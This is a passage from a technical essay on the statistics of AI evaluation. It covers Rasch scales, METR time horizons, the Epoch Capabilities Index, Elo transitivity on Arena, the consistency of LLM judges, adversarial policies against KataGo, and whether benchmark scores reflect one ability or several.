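The units also depend on the choice of curve. Here are three AI systems that answer an easy question of difficulty 0 and a hard one of difficulty 2:

| System | Ability θ | Stretched ability s = e^θ | Easy question | Hard question |
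|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 12% |
| B | 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 27% |
| C | 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 50% |

The Rasch curve produces the percentages from θ. If each difficulty b becomes d = e^b, another curve produces exactly the same percentages from s:

P(right) = s / (s + d)

C's gain over B equals B's gain over A on the first scale but is 2.7 times as large on the second. Any given set of answers has the same probability under both scales, so collecting more data cannot show which is correct. The same is true of any other increasing function of θ, provided the analyst adjusts the questions' curves to match. Only the order of the systems is the same on all of these scales.

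Benchmark percentages have the same limitation. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, which has 300 hard problems. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores don't show how much better. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets its units by assuming that all benchmarks follow the same logistic curve, differing only by a shift and a stretch. A straight line on that scale would be an exponential curve on the scale of s.

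A claim such as "twice the gain" therefore needs a reference point outside the answers. METR's time horizon uses human working time, but the size of a gain still depends on whether it is counted in hours or doublings. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. That step was larger in hours than all the progress before it, but it was 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.2 between GPT-4's four minutes and Opus 4.5. Hours are the natural unit for someone who wants to hand over work that people now do, but a strange one for ability, because few people would say that a two-month step outweighed all earlier progress in AI.

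### Benchmarks that follow the models

Researchers write benchmarks to distinguish between the AI models available at the time, and they stop using benchmarks that every model passes. The tests therefore change along with the models, and a change in the tests can be mistaken for a change in the models' progress.

If AI models' recall of facts always improved by one unit a year and their multi-step reasoning by two, an index that relied on recall tests until 2024 and on reasoning tests afterwards would start to rise twice as fast in 2024, although neither skill had sped up. Something like this may have happened. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills at which reasoning models are strongest. In the fit behind the Epoch index, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones.

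METR's tasks also change in kind as they get longer, from single software actions to tasks that need many steps. If an AI model's chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 60%, its odds of success rise 1.5-fold on a one-step task and 2.6-fold on a five-step task. Steady progress could therefore look faster once models have mastered the short tasks. The Epoch index and the time horizon both began rising faster in about 2024, and people cite each as support for the other. But both also began to rely on reasoning tasks at about the time reasoning models appeared, so the same artefact may explain both accelerations.

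This explanation is possible, but nobody has shown that it is correct. It also has little effect on the order of the models, which hardly depends on the units. Replacing the Epoch scores with simple ranks gives a series that correlates with the original at about 0.97. Scoring each AI model only on benchmarks that existed before it would be a useful check. If the acceleration vanished, that would be strong evidence of an artefact, but if it survived, the case would be less clear, because the older benchmarks were also written with some models in mind.

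### Four trends through the same points

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with an item response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. All four predicted left-out results about equally well, but their forecasts for 50% success were very different:

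| Trend in ability | Month-long tasks | 125-year tasks | 95% interval for 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never | – |

(A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. Some forecasters use 125 years as the threshold for an AI that can fully automate coding.)

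A member of METR's staff replied that the data go back to 2019, and that only the straight line and a slightly faster power law would probably fit the whole period well. Moss added the older results, and the four shapes still scored about the same. METR defends its exponential trend by pointing out that it fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola did. That rules out some shapes, but not the ones Moss compared. The choice among those depends mostly on the forecaster's prior beliefs.

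New results don't settle the matter quickly either. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked too low. But the estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval includes the 6.5 hours or so that the long-run trend of slightly under two doublings a year would have predicted for that date.

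### Typical tasks and random tasks

An 80% time horizon can mean either the task length at which an AI model has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty for that length, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of randomly chosen tasks.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on the typical one-hour task, but half of all one-hour tasks are two logits easier than that and half are two logits harder. Its chances are then 97% and 35%, an average of 66%. If halving a task's length adds 0.6 logits, the tasks must be about 3.4 times shorter for the model to average 80%. The two definitions agree at 50%, because the model's chances of 88% on the easier tasks and 12% on the harder ones average to 50%.

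Moss found a much larger gap in METR's data, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss at first took METR's figures to refer to typical tasks. METR's staff replied that their curve runs through the results of all tasks of a given length, so it is closer to the random-task definition, and Moss accepted the correction.

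Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the random-task definition is right, but his statistical model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss's random-task figure for one recent AI model was about an eighth of METR's. Two analyses that share a definition therefore differ by more than a factor of ten. Barry suspected that the discrepancy came from tasks whose human times are only estimates, since errors in those times look like differences in difficulty. That is plausible, but confirming it would take a joint analysis. Until then, exact figures for 80% horizons are too uncertain to rely on.

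### METR's note on its own assumptions

In March 2026, METR published a note by Barry on how far its results depend on such choices. It had just corrected a mistake, a penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow, and the correction had cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The note tries other changes, with these results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
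| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only unpublished tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only unpublished tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is odd because better results lower the horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a failure there greatly lowers the log-likelihood. If the predicted chance of failure is 0.1%, one failure lowers it by 6.9, compared with 2.3 if the chance is 10%. Failures on easy tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower, and it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the horizon shorter.

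Errors in human times matter because the tasks that seem longest are often those whose times are too high. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of the true value, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. To correct for these errors, Barry added extra noise, measured its effect on the horizon and extrapolated back to zero noise. This gives only a rough estimate, and the true reduction in the horizon could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

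The drop on unpublished tasks came almost entirely from five research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. A difference of nearly five hours can therefore depend on a handful of tasks, even without cheating.

Barry concluded that reasonable analyses mostly stay within METR's wide intervals and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. METR's enlargement of its task set in January 2026 supports the second point. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which raised the implied growth from tenfold to seventeenfold a year. That shift is about twice as large as any that ErnestScribbler found from uncertainty in the human times. METR acknowledged that the new tasks slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.

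### Predictions as the test

The pragmatic answer to the theorists is that a scale becomes trustworthy by predicting results not used to fit it. On this view, people can use an ability score without first settling whether the ability really exists.

METR's scale does well by this standard on software tasks. Giving all AI models the same slope improves its predictions of held-out results, and Nguyen and Fithian improved on that version by letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time. Their two statistical models did better on all 12 of their measures, and most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

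They then plotted each AI model's fitted ability instead of its horizon. After rescaling, the abilities almost matched the horizons from the simpler method, and did so more closely than the improved horizons had. METR's plot may therefore show ability on its tasks well, even where the minutes on its axis are wrong.

Accurate prediction can't establish that a scale has equal units, though. The two scales in the table of systems A, B and C predict every answer equally well, so predicting answers to new questions correctly supports using a scale to forecast success rates, but doesn't show whether one gain was twice as large as another.

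A scale that predicts well on familiar tests may also fail on new ones. The *ADELE technical blog* raises this problem with abilities that researchers extract from benchmark scores, and proposes defining the capabilities in advance instead. Anchoring a scale to the time people take to complete tasks has a similar limit. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that other researchers found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. A model's time horizon for video would therefore reveal little about which videos it could understand, even though the units would be familiar.

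## Are contests between AI systems transitive?

A rating system can predict contests that nobody has held, but those predictions can go wrong in two ways. The results may form a cycle, as they did for the three Go programs. Or they may follow a clear order, with A favored over B and B over C, while the log-odds of A beating C differ from the sum of the log-odds for the other two pairings. Writers on ratings often call both problems non-transitivity, but a correct ranking still exists in the second case.

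Suppose A beats B in 60% of their games and B beats C in 60% of theirs. Each result means odds of 1.5 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies these odds, so it predicts odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%, for A against C. If A actually beats C 90% of the time, the results are transitive but not additive. Fitted to equal numbers of games for each pair, the model predicts 68% for A against B, 68% for B against C and 82% for A against C. It ranks the three systems correctly, but each prediction is off by about 8 percentage points.

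Elo can also rank players in the wrong order when their results are transitive but not additive, as *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows with a three-player example. In one case of that example, A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is favoured against both opponents, but B wins more games in total, so the Elo fit rates B 77 points above A. It therefore predicts that B will win 61% of its games against A, although B wins only 45%.

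Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove that this can't happen with unlimited data if all players meet equally often and the results satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that a stronger player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. The proof doesn't cover schedules in which some pairs meet more often than others. In one of their examples, B would beat C 60% of the time, but the two never meet and are linked only through D and E. C beats E 99% of the time, D beats E 51% of the time, and B beats D 70% of the time. Adding the log-odds along this chain puts C about 645 points above B, which predicts that C would beat B 98% of the time. Arena carries the same risk because many pairs of models there have never met.

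### Strength and consistency

Bertrand and colleagues propose a method called disc decomposition, which gives each player two numbers, u and v:

logit P(i beats j) = u_i v_j − v_i u_j

This is the extra term in multidimensional Elo, without the ordinary ratings. They call a set of results that follows this formula a disc game and prove that, borderline cases aside, it is either fully transitive or fully cyclic. To see which, plot each player as a point with coordinates u and v. If the points surround the origin, as they do for rock, paper and scissors, the game is cyclic. If they all lie on one side of a line through the origin, the game is transitive, and it is possible to choose coordinates that make every v positive. With s = u/v, the formula then becomes

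logit P(i beats j) = v_i v_j (s_i − s_j)

Here s is a player's strength and v is its consistency. The stronger player is always the favourite, but a player with low consistency gets results closer to even against everyone. If every v is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

In the example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 90%, A, B and C can have strengths of 1, 0 and −1 and consistencies of 1.05, 0.39 and 1.05. A's lead over B is then 1.05 × 0.39 × 1 = 0.41 logits, a win rate of 60%, and its lead over C is 1.05 × 1.05 × 2 = 2.2 logits, a win rate of 90%. Two numbers per player can fit any three-player table exactly, so only larger tables test the method.

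A larger table may need several disc games added together. Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one of these disc games is transitive, and they call the whole game transitive if the largest disc game is.

Disc decomposition was tested on tables of results between game-playing programs, with 20% of the pairings hidden and predicted from the rest. Averaged over all the games, it predicted the hidden results better than Elo. It also did better than multidimensional Elo while using fewer numbers per player. The gains were largest in games known for cycles, such as Blotto and Kuhn poker.

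They also analysed 4.7 million online chess games between strong human players. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main disc game was fully transitive. StarCraft II tournaments looked less transitive, even with more than 200 games per pair. These results describe only the largest component, so smaller cycles may remain in both games.

### Why Elo often predicts well anyway

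Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, including 1.5 million Arena battles. They split each dataset in half and fitted ratings to the first half. They then fitted two models to the second half, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and one with the first-half ratings as extra predictors. If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the extra predictors can only fit noise, and a likelihood-ratio test shows whether they improve the fit more than chance would.

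The first test rejected Bradley–Terry on six of the datasets, but not on Arena or the card game Hearthstone, where the "players" are 27 types of deck. For these two, Tang and colleagues took extra predictors from a disc game instead, and the test then rejected Bradley–Terry with p-values of 0.001 for Arena and below 0.0001 for Hearthstone. Trying a second test after the first one fails makes a false positive more likely, but a third version, based on running Elo ratings, rejected the model even more strongly on both.

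So Bradley–Terry fails on all eight datasets. But a test with 1.5 million battles can detect errors too small to matter, and it can also reject the model because abilities changed over time. Tang and colleagues therefore compared how well different methods predicted each result from the earlier ones. The measure is log loss, the average of −log of the probability given to what happened. Always predicting 50% gives 0.6931, and lower is better:

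| Method | Arena | Hearthstone |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.6607 | 0.6898 |
| Glicko | 0.6602 | 0.6893 |
| TrueSkill | 0.6611 | 0.6894 |
| Elo2k (several numbers per player, allows cycles) | 0.6611 | 0.6847 |
| Separate win rate for each pair | 0.6619 | 0.6853 |

On Arena, the methods that allow cycles had no advantage. On Hearthstone, Elo2k, one of those methods, improved on coin-flipping by about two and a half times as much as Elo did, which makes sense for a game in which some decks counter others. Elo, Glicko or TrueSkill had the lowest loss on seven of the eight datasets, and plain Elo beat Elo2k on five.

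Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting a method's total loss into two parts:

total loss = loss of the best fixed ratings in hindsight + regret

The first part measures misfit, which is lower for a richer model. Regret is the extra error from learning the ratings along the way, and it tends to be higher for a richer model because there is more to learn. A separate win rate for each pair of the 7,245 tennis players in one dataset would require 26 million numbers, but the dataset has only 190,230 matches.

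Elo also has a guarantee on regret, because its update is a gradient step on a convex loss. With N players and T games, the average regret per game is at most

C √(N/T)

for some constant C, even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong and abilities change. This "no-regret" guarantee means that with enough games, Elo predicts about as well as the best fixed ratings would have. It requires updates that shrink over time, and it is loose. With the bounds that Tang and colleagues use, C is about 21, so the limit for Arena is 0.20, six times Elo's whole improvement over coin-flipping. The guarantee rules out a disaster but doesn't explain why Elo beat richer methods.

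Scarce data better explains Elo's success. In simulations of 100,000 games that violated additivity, Elo predicted well with 1,000 players, but richer methods could outperform it with only 100. In real data, the richer methods had high regret when a dataset had fewer than about 1,000 games per player. Among Go players with at least 5,000 games each, Elo2k outperformed Elo.

Arena has more than 11,000 battles per model, so a shortage of data can't explain why Elo2k failed to help there. Even in hindsight, the best Elo2k fit was hardly better than the best Elo fit. Arena's votes depart from the Bradley–Terry model, but not by enough to affect predictions much.

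### Near-copies on Arena

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) applied the Hodge decomposition to 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part, which ratings can't explain, made up 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce an average of 2.5%. After allowing for noise, describing the votes with one rating per model lost only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote.

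Xing suggests that limited attention may be the cause, because voters can miss large differences in quality that are hard to see. Votes on such a pair would be closer to even than the models' ratings imply. Xing also notes that pooling votes from different users and prompts could produce the same pattern.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern for models that are hard to tell apart because they are closely related. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, although their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. One explanation is that near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters compare them on those alone, while a choice between unrelated models depends more on taste.

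Bakshi and colleagues added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry model:

logit P(i beats j) = k (θ_i − θ_j)

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of relatives from 1.8 million votes:

| Relationship | k, ties left out | 95% interval | k, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.19 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.10 |
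| Other models from the same company | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.06 |

With k at 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. Because k is positive, the higher-rated model is still the favourite in every pairing, so the effect breaks additivity but creates no cycles.

Correcting for it hardly changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. No model moved by more than 8 Elo points, and no two related models swapped places. The correction matters more to a company that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues advise measuring this with votes between the two versions, and estimate that about 260 votes would give the win rate to within 3 percentage points.

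Statistical models that allow cycles were of little use in tests. They reduced the log loss on new votes by at most 0.0002, from about 1.05, and did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairings absent from their training data. Some cycles appear in Arena's early data. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three weak chatbots, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy. GPT-4, by contrast, beat every other model in the paper's selection. Chance can produce a cycle among closely matched models, but researchers have also found this pattern in games, with cycles among weak competitors and a clear winner at the top.

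### Spinning tops

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the strategies in most games people enjoy form the shape of a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents the number of cycles at that strength. The top is widest in the middle, where players have many styles that counter one another. It narrows towards perfect play, because fewer styles work against strong opponents, and at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything else.

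"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" (Czarnecki et al., 2020) proves that very long cycles exist in many games. In the proof, two players use their early moves to signal which strategy each is following, and then one lets the other win according to a table agreed in advance. The table can contain any cycle, and the cycle can be longer when the players can exchange more information before the result is settled. In Go, it can include at least 2^1000 strategies. Nobody who wants to win plays like this, so the proof is little help in predicting how often real players will meet a cycle.

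Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the spinning-top shape by dividing strategies into layers. They found the Nash equilibrium of a table of results, set aside the strategies in it as the highest layer, and repeated this on the rest. The size of each layer shows how wide the spinning top is at that level. They found the predicted shape in all nine games they tested.

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found that cycles in online chess between humans were most common at middling ratings and rarer at higher and lower ones. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Bertrand and colleagues' highly transitive chess results fit this pattern, since they came from strong players.

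### Superhuman Go programs and weak opponents

Cycles can involve even very strong programs, so ratings are not necessarily most reliable for the strongest ones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. One of them won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that played far better than any human. Amateurs could beat this opponent, which formed a cycle because KataGo beats amateurs.

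KataGo's developer then added positions from such games to KataGo's training. The original opponent stopped winning, but after further training of its own, it won 47% of its games against the updated KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **KataGo's own extra training.** A new opponent won 91% of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023. Another won 56% against a May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.
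- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final program nearly always beat the opponents from earlier rounds. A newly trained opponent still won 81% of its games against it, using less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defence.
- **A different type of neural network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, but it had the same weakness.

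The defences worked against known opponents but not against new ones, although the second defence made attacks harder when the program searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues describe the problem as a gap between average-case and worst-case performance. A rating measures only average performance, so it doesn't show whether an opponent trained to find a weakness could beat the program.

These results don't refute the spinning-top hypothesis that cycles disappear close to perfect play. But they show that a program can be far stronger than any human and still be too far from perfect play to avoid cycles.

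### Language models as judges

Many evaluators save money by having a language model, instead of people, choose the better of two answers. In AlpacaEval, a popular test of this kind, the judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. The ranking depends on which baseline the evaluators chose, unless the judge's preferences are transitive and the gaps between models are consistent.

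Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compare the answers of three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of the prompts, with the highest rate when all three models were similar in ability. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%. Flipping a coin for each comparison would produce non-transitive preferences 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance. The order of the answers affected at least one of its comparisons on over 96% of the prompts.

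Later studies found a wide range of rates:

| Study | Judge | Non-transitive |
|---|---|---|
| *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) | GPT-4o | 4.7% of tests |
| | Llama-4 | 12.2% of tests |
| | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% of tests |
| Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR* | Qwen2.5-Max | 68% of answers |

The last figure looks much worse mainly because Yu and colleagues counted every answer in a group connected by inconsistent preferences. They compared many answers to each prompt, so a few odd verdicts can add a large group to the count. When they removed inconsistent verdicts from the data used to train a smaller judge, the judge's rate on this measure fell from 64% to 51%, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

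A more transitive judge isn't necessarily a better one. For example, a judge that always preferred the longer answer would be perfectly transitive. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that larger models were generally more transitive than smaller ones from the same family, but that Gemma-3-4B agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-5.4-nano despite being much less transitive.

Averaging removes most inconsistencies. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts and both orders of the answers. The gaps between models still depended on the opponent. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won 68% against Claude, but it won 72%. Small differences like this can reorder closely matched models. When each of the 20 models took a turn as the baseline,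 only 20% of them kept the same rank throughout.

A round-robin, in which every model meets every other, avoids relying on one baseline. Xu and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results and compared the ranking with Arena's. With both methods corrected for answer length, Kendall's τ with Arena was 0.86 for the round-robin and 0.82 for AlpacaEval's fixed baseline, which means the round-robin put about four more of the 190 pairs of models in the same order as Arena. The round-robin reduced the effect of the judge's inconsistencies on each model's rating by spreading them over 19 opponents, though it did not make the judge more consistent.

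The drawback of a full round-robin is that 20 models require 190 pairings instead of 19. Xu and colleagues reduce this number by matching a new model first against one near the middle of the list, then against stronger or weaker ones depending on the results. Placing a model on a list of 20 takes about five pairings this way, and the resulting rankings agreed with Arena almost as well as those from the full round-robin.

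## Do models differ in one ability or in several?

On Arena, giving each model several numbers instead of one hardly improved the predictions. But Arena's votes pool every kind of prompt, while people read benchmark scores as evidence of particular skills, such as coding or legal knowledge. A single number per model is enough to describe those skills only if a model that leads in one skill leads by a similar amount in the others.

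Suppose four AI models take a test with 100 coding questions and 100 law questions, all of difficulty 0. Each model has a separate ability for each skill:

| Model | Coding ability | Law ability | Coding score | Law score | Average score | Single fitted ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 88% | 73% | 81% | 1.42 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 50% | 88% | 69% | 0.80 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 73% | 50% | 62% | 0.47 |
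| D | −1 | −1 | 27% | 27% | 27% | −1.00 |

The last column comes from a Rasch fit to all 200 questions, and it ranks the models correctly by average score. But the fit predicts that A will score 81% and B 69% on any set of these questions. A law firm that relies on this prediction will choose A, although B is 15 points better at law. A programmer who can't afford A will choose B over C and get correct answers 50% of the time instead of 73%.

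### Looking for a second ability

Analysts have three main ways to test whether one ability is enough to explain the differences between models. The oldest, factor analysis, starts from the correlations between tasks across many test-takers. It separates the variation that tasks share from the variation specific to one task, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains. A related method, principal component analysis, calculates the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how much of the variation each component explains.

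In the example, coding and law scores correlate at 0.49 across the four models. The correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 1.49 and 0.51, so the first component explains 74% of the variance, even though each model has two separate abilities. A large first component therefore doesn't mean that users can ignore the second.

Chance also produces some large eigenvalues. Parallel analysis therefore generates random tables of the same size and keeps only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random tables. Right-or-wrong answers need a stricter comparison, because questions of similar difficulty correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest, which can create a second large eigenvalue even with only one ability. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) gives an example with 24 models and 391 questions. Random answers would produce eigenvalues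 up to about 25.4, but answers simulated from a single ability typically had a second eigenvalue of 28.2.

The second way is to hide some answers, fit the rest with one ability and with several, and compare the predictions. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, did this with more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. These are four of the six structures they compared:

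| Structure | Misfit to the correlations | Accuracy on hidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| A separate ability for each benchmark, freely correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| One general ability plus a specific one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The accuracy measure is the chance that the fit gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. The freely correlated abilities matched the observed correlations well but predicted hidden answers worst, which suggests overfitting. The last structure, a bifactor model, did well on both measures. Unrelated abilities predicted hidden answers just as well as the bifactor model, so the case for a general ability depends on the correlations between benchmarks, which unrelated abilities can't explain.

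The third way is to look at the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted results. In the example, B scores 19 points lower than predicted on coding and 19 higher on law, while C scores 12 higher on coding and 12 lower on law. If one ability were enough to explain the results, residuals would be no more alike within a subject than across subjects.

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) reports almost no such pattern in 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in eight subject areas. The subject labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main components of 29 models' answers. In data simulated from a single ability, they explained 3.1% on average and more than 4.2% in only one simulation in twenty. Further simulations showed that 29 models were enough to detect clearly distinct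 subject abilities, but not small differences between them. However, the models' rankings varied between subjects slightly more than would be expected if the models differed in only one ability.

### The general factor

Most analyses of capability benchmarks find one dominant factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found such a factor across 591 models and called it "artificial general ability". In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Krumdick and colleagues found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance in their 163 tasks, though parallel analysis supported up to three factors. By contrast, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors in eight safety benchmarks.

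Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

### What the general factor leaves out

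The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single ability score, and its prediction errors show where one score is too simple. Ho and colleagues found that the method predicted scores on most benchmarks well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, Claude models such as Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini models such as 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for images.

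Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for the same kind of pattern. The first component explained about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. On the second, benchmarks of computer use and long tasks had positive weights, while video understanding and the hardest FrontierMath problems had negative ones. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the author named it "Claudiness".

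The second component was only borderline larger than in random data. The analysis also filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the table look more one-dimensional than it is. But a later analysis found much the same pattern. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate a model's ability from the benchmarks in one field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160.

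According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have scored above their general index in software engineering and below it in mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since it was less than one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The two subject indices can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software engineering, because Epoch AI scales both to rise at the same pace as the general index.

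### Several abilities and the rotation problem

Multidimensional item response theory gives each AI model several abilities and each question a discrimination for each of them. With two abilities,

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d))

where d sets how hard the question is. In the example of four models, coding questions have discriminations of 1 for coding and 0 for law, law questions have the reverse, and d is 0 for all of them.

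The answers can't determine what the two abilities are. Replace them with

g = (coding + law)/√2 and t = (coding − law)/√2

so that g is a general ability and t is a leaning towards coding. A's abilities change from 2 and 1 to 2.12 and 0.71. The discriminations become 0.71 and 0.71 for coding questions, and 0.71 and −0.71 for law questions. On a coding question, A's logit is 0.71 × 2.12 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 2, and on a law question it is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, exactly as before.

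This change rotates the axes by 45 degrees, but rotating them by any angle leaves every prediction the same. Collecting more answers therefore can't show whether models have separate coding and law abilities or a general ability and a leaning toward one subject. To choose between these descriptions, analysts can decide in advance which questions depend on which ability, or pick the rotation that gives each question only one large discrimination. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) adds that even when extra abilities improve predictions of hidden answers, the statistical fit does not label those abilities.

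The size of the general factor can also depend on how analysts scale the scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning problems. With raw scores, one factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. After Kearns converted the scores to logits and added model size to the fit, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor had been a proxy for size. But with logits alone, the two factors explained 41% and 37%, so the change of scale seems to have mattered much more than the adjustment for size.

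A 2026 extension of the ECI uses four abilities and puts people on the same scales as AI models. Most people find abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI easy and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so a single ability can't fit both. The developers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most:

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people |
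|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles | Around skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and hard mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software projects | Around skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, because nobody ran these tests on recent models |

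Only 6% of the table had scores, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the developers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than a single ability did, but this is partly because the table included people, so the result doesn't show that four abilities are needed to describe AI models alone.

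### A map of models and questions

In November 2026, Luo and colleagues used a latent space item response model, which places every AI model and every question on a two-dimensional map. It extends the Rasch model with a penalty for distance:

logit P(right) = θ + β − distance between model and question

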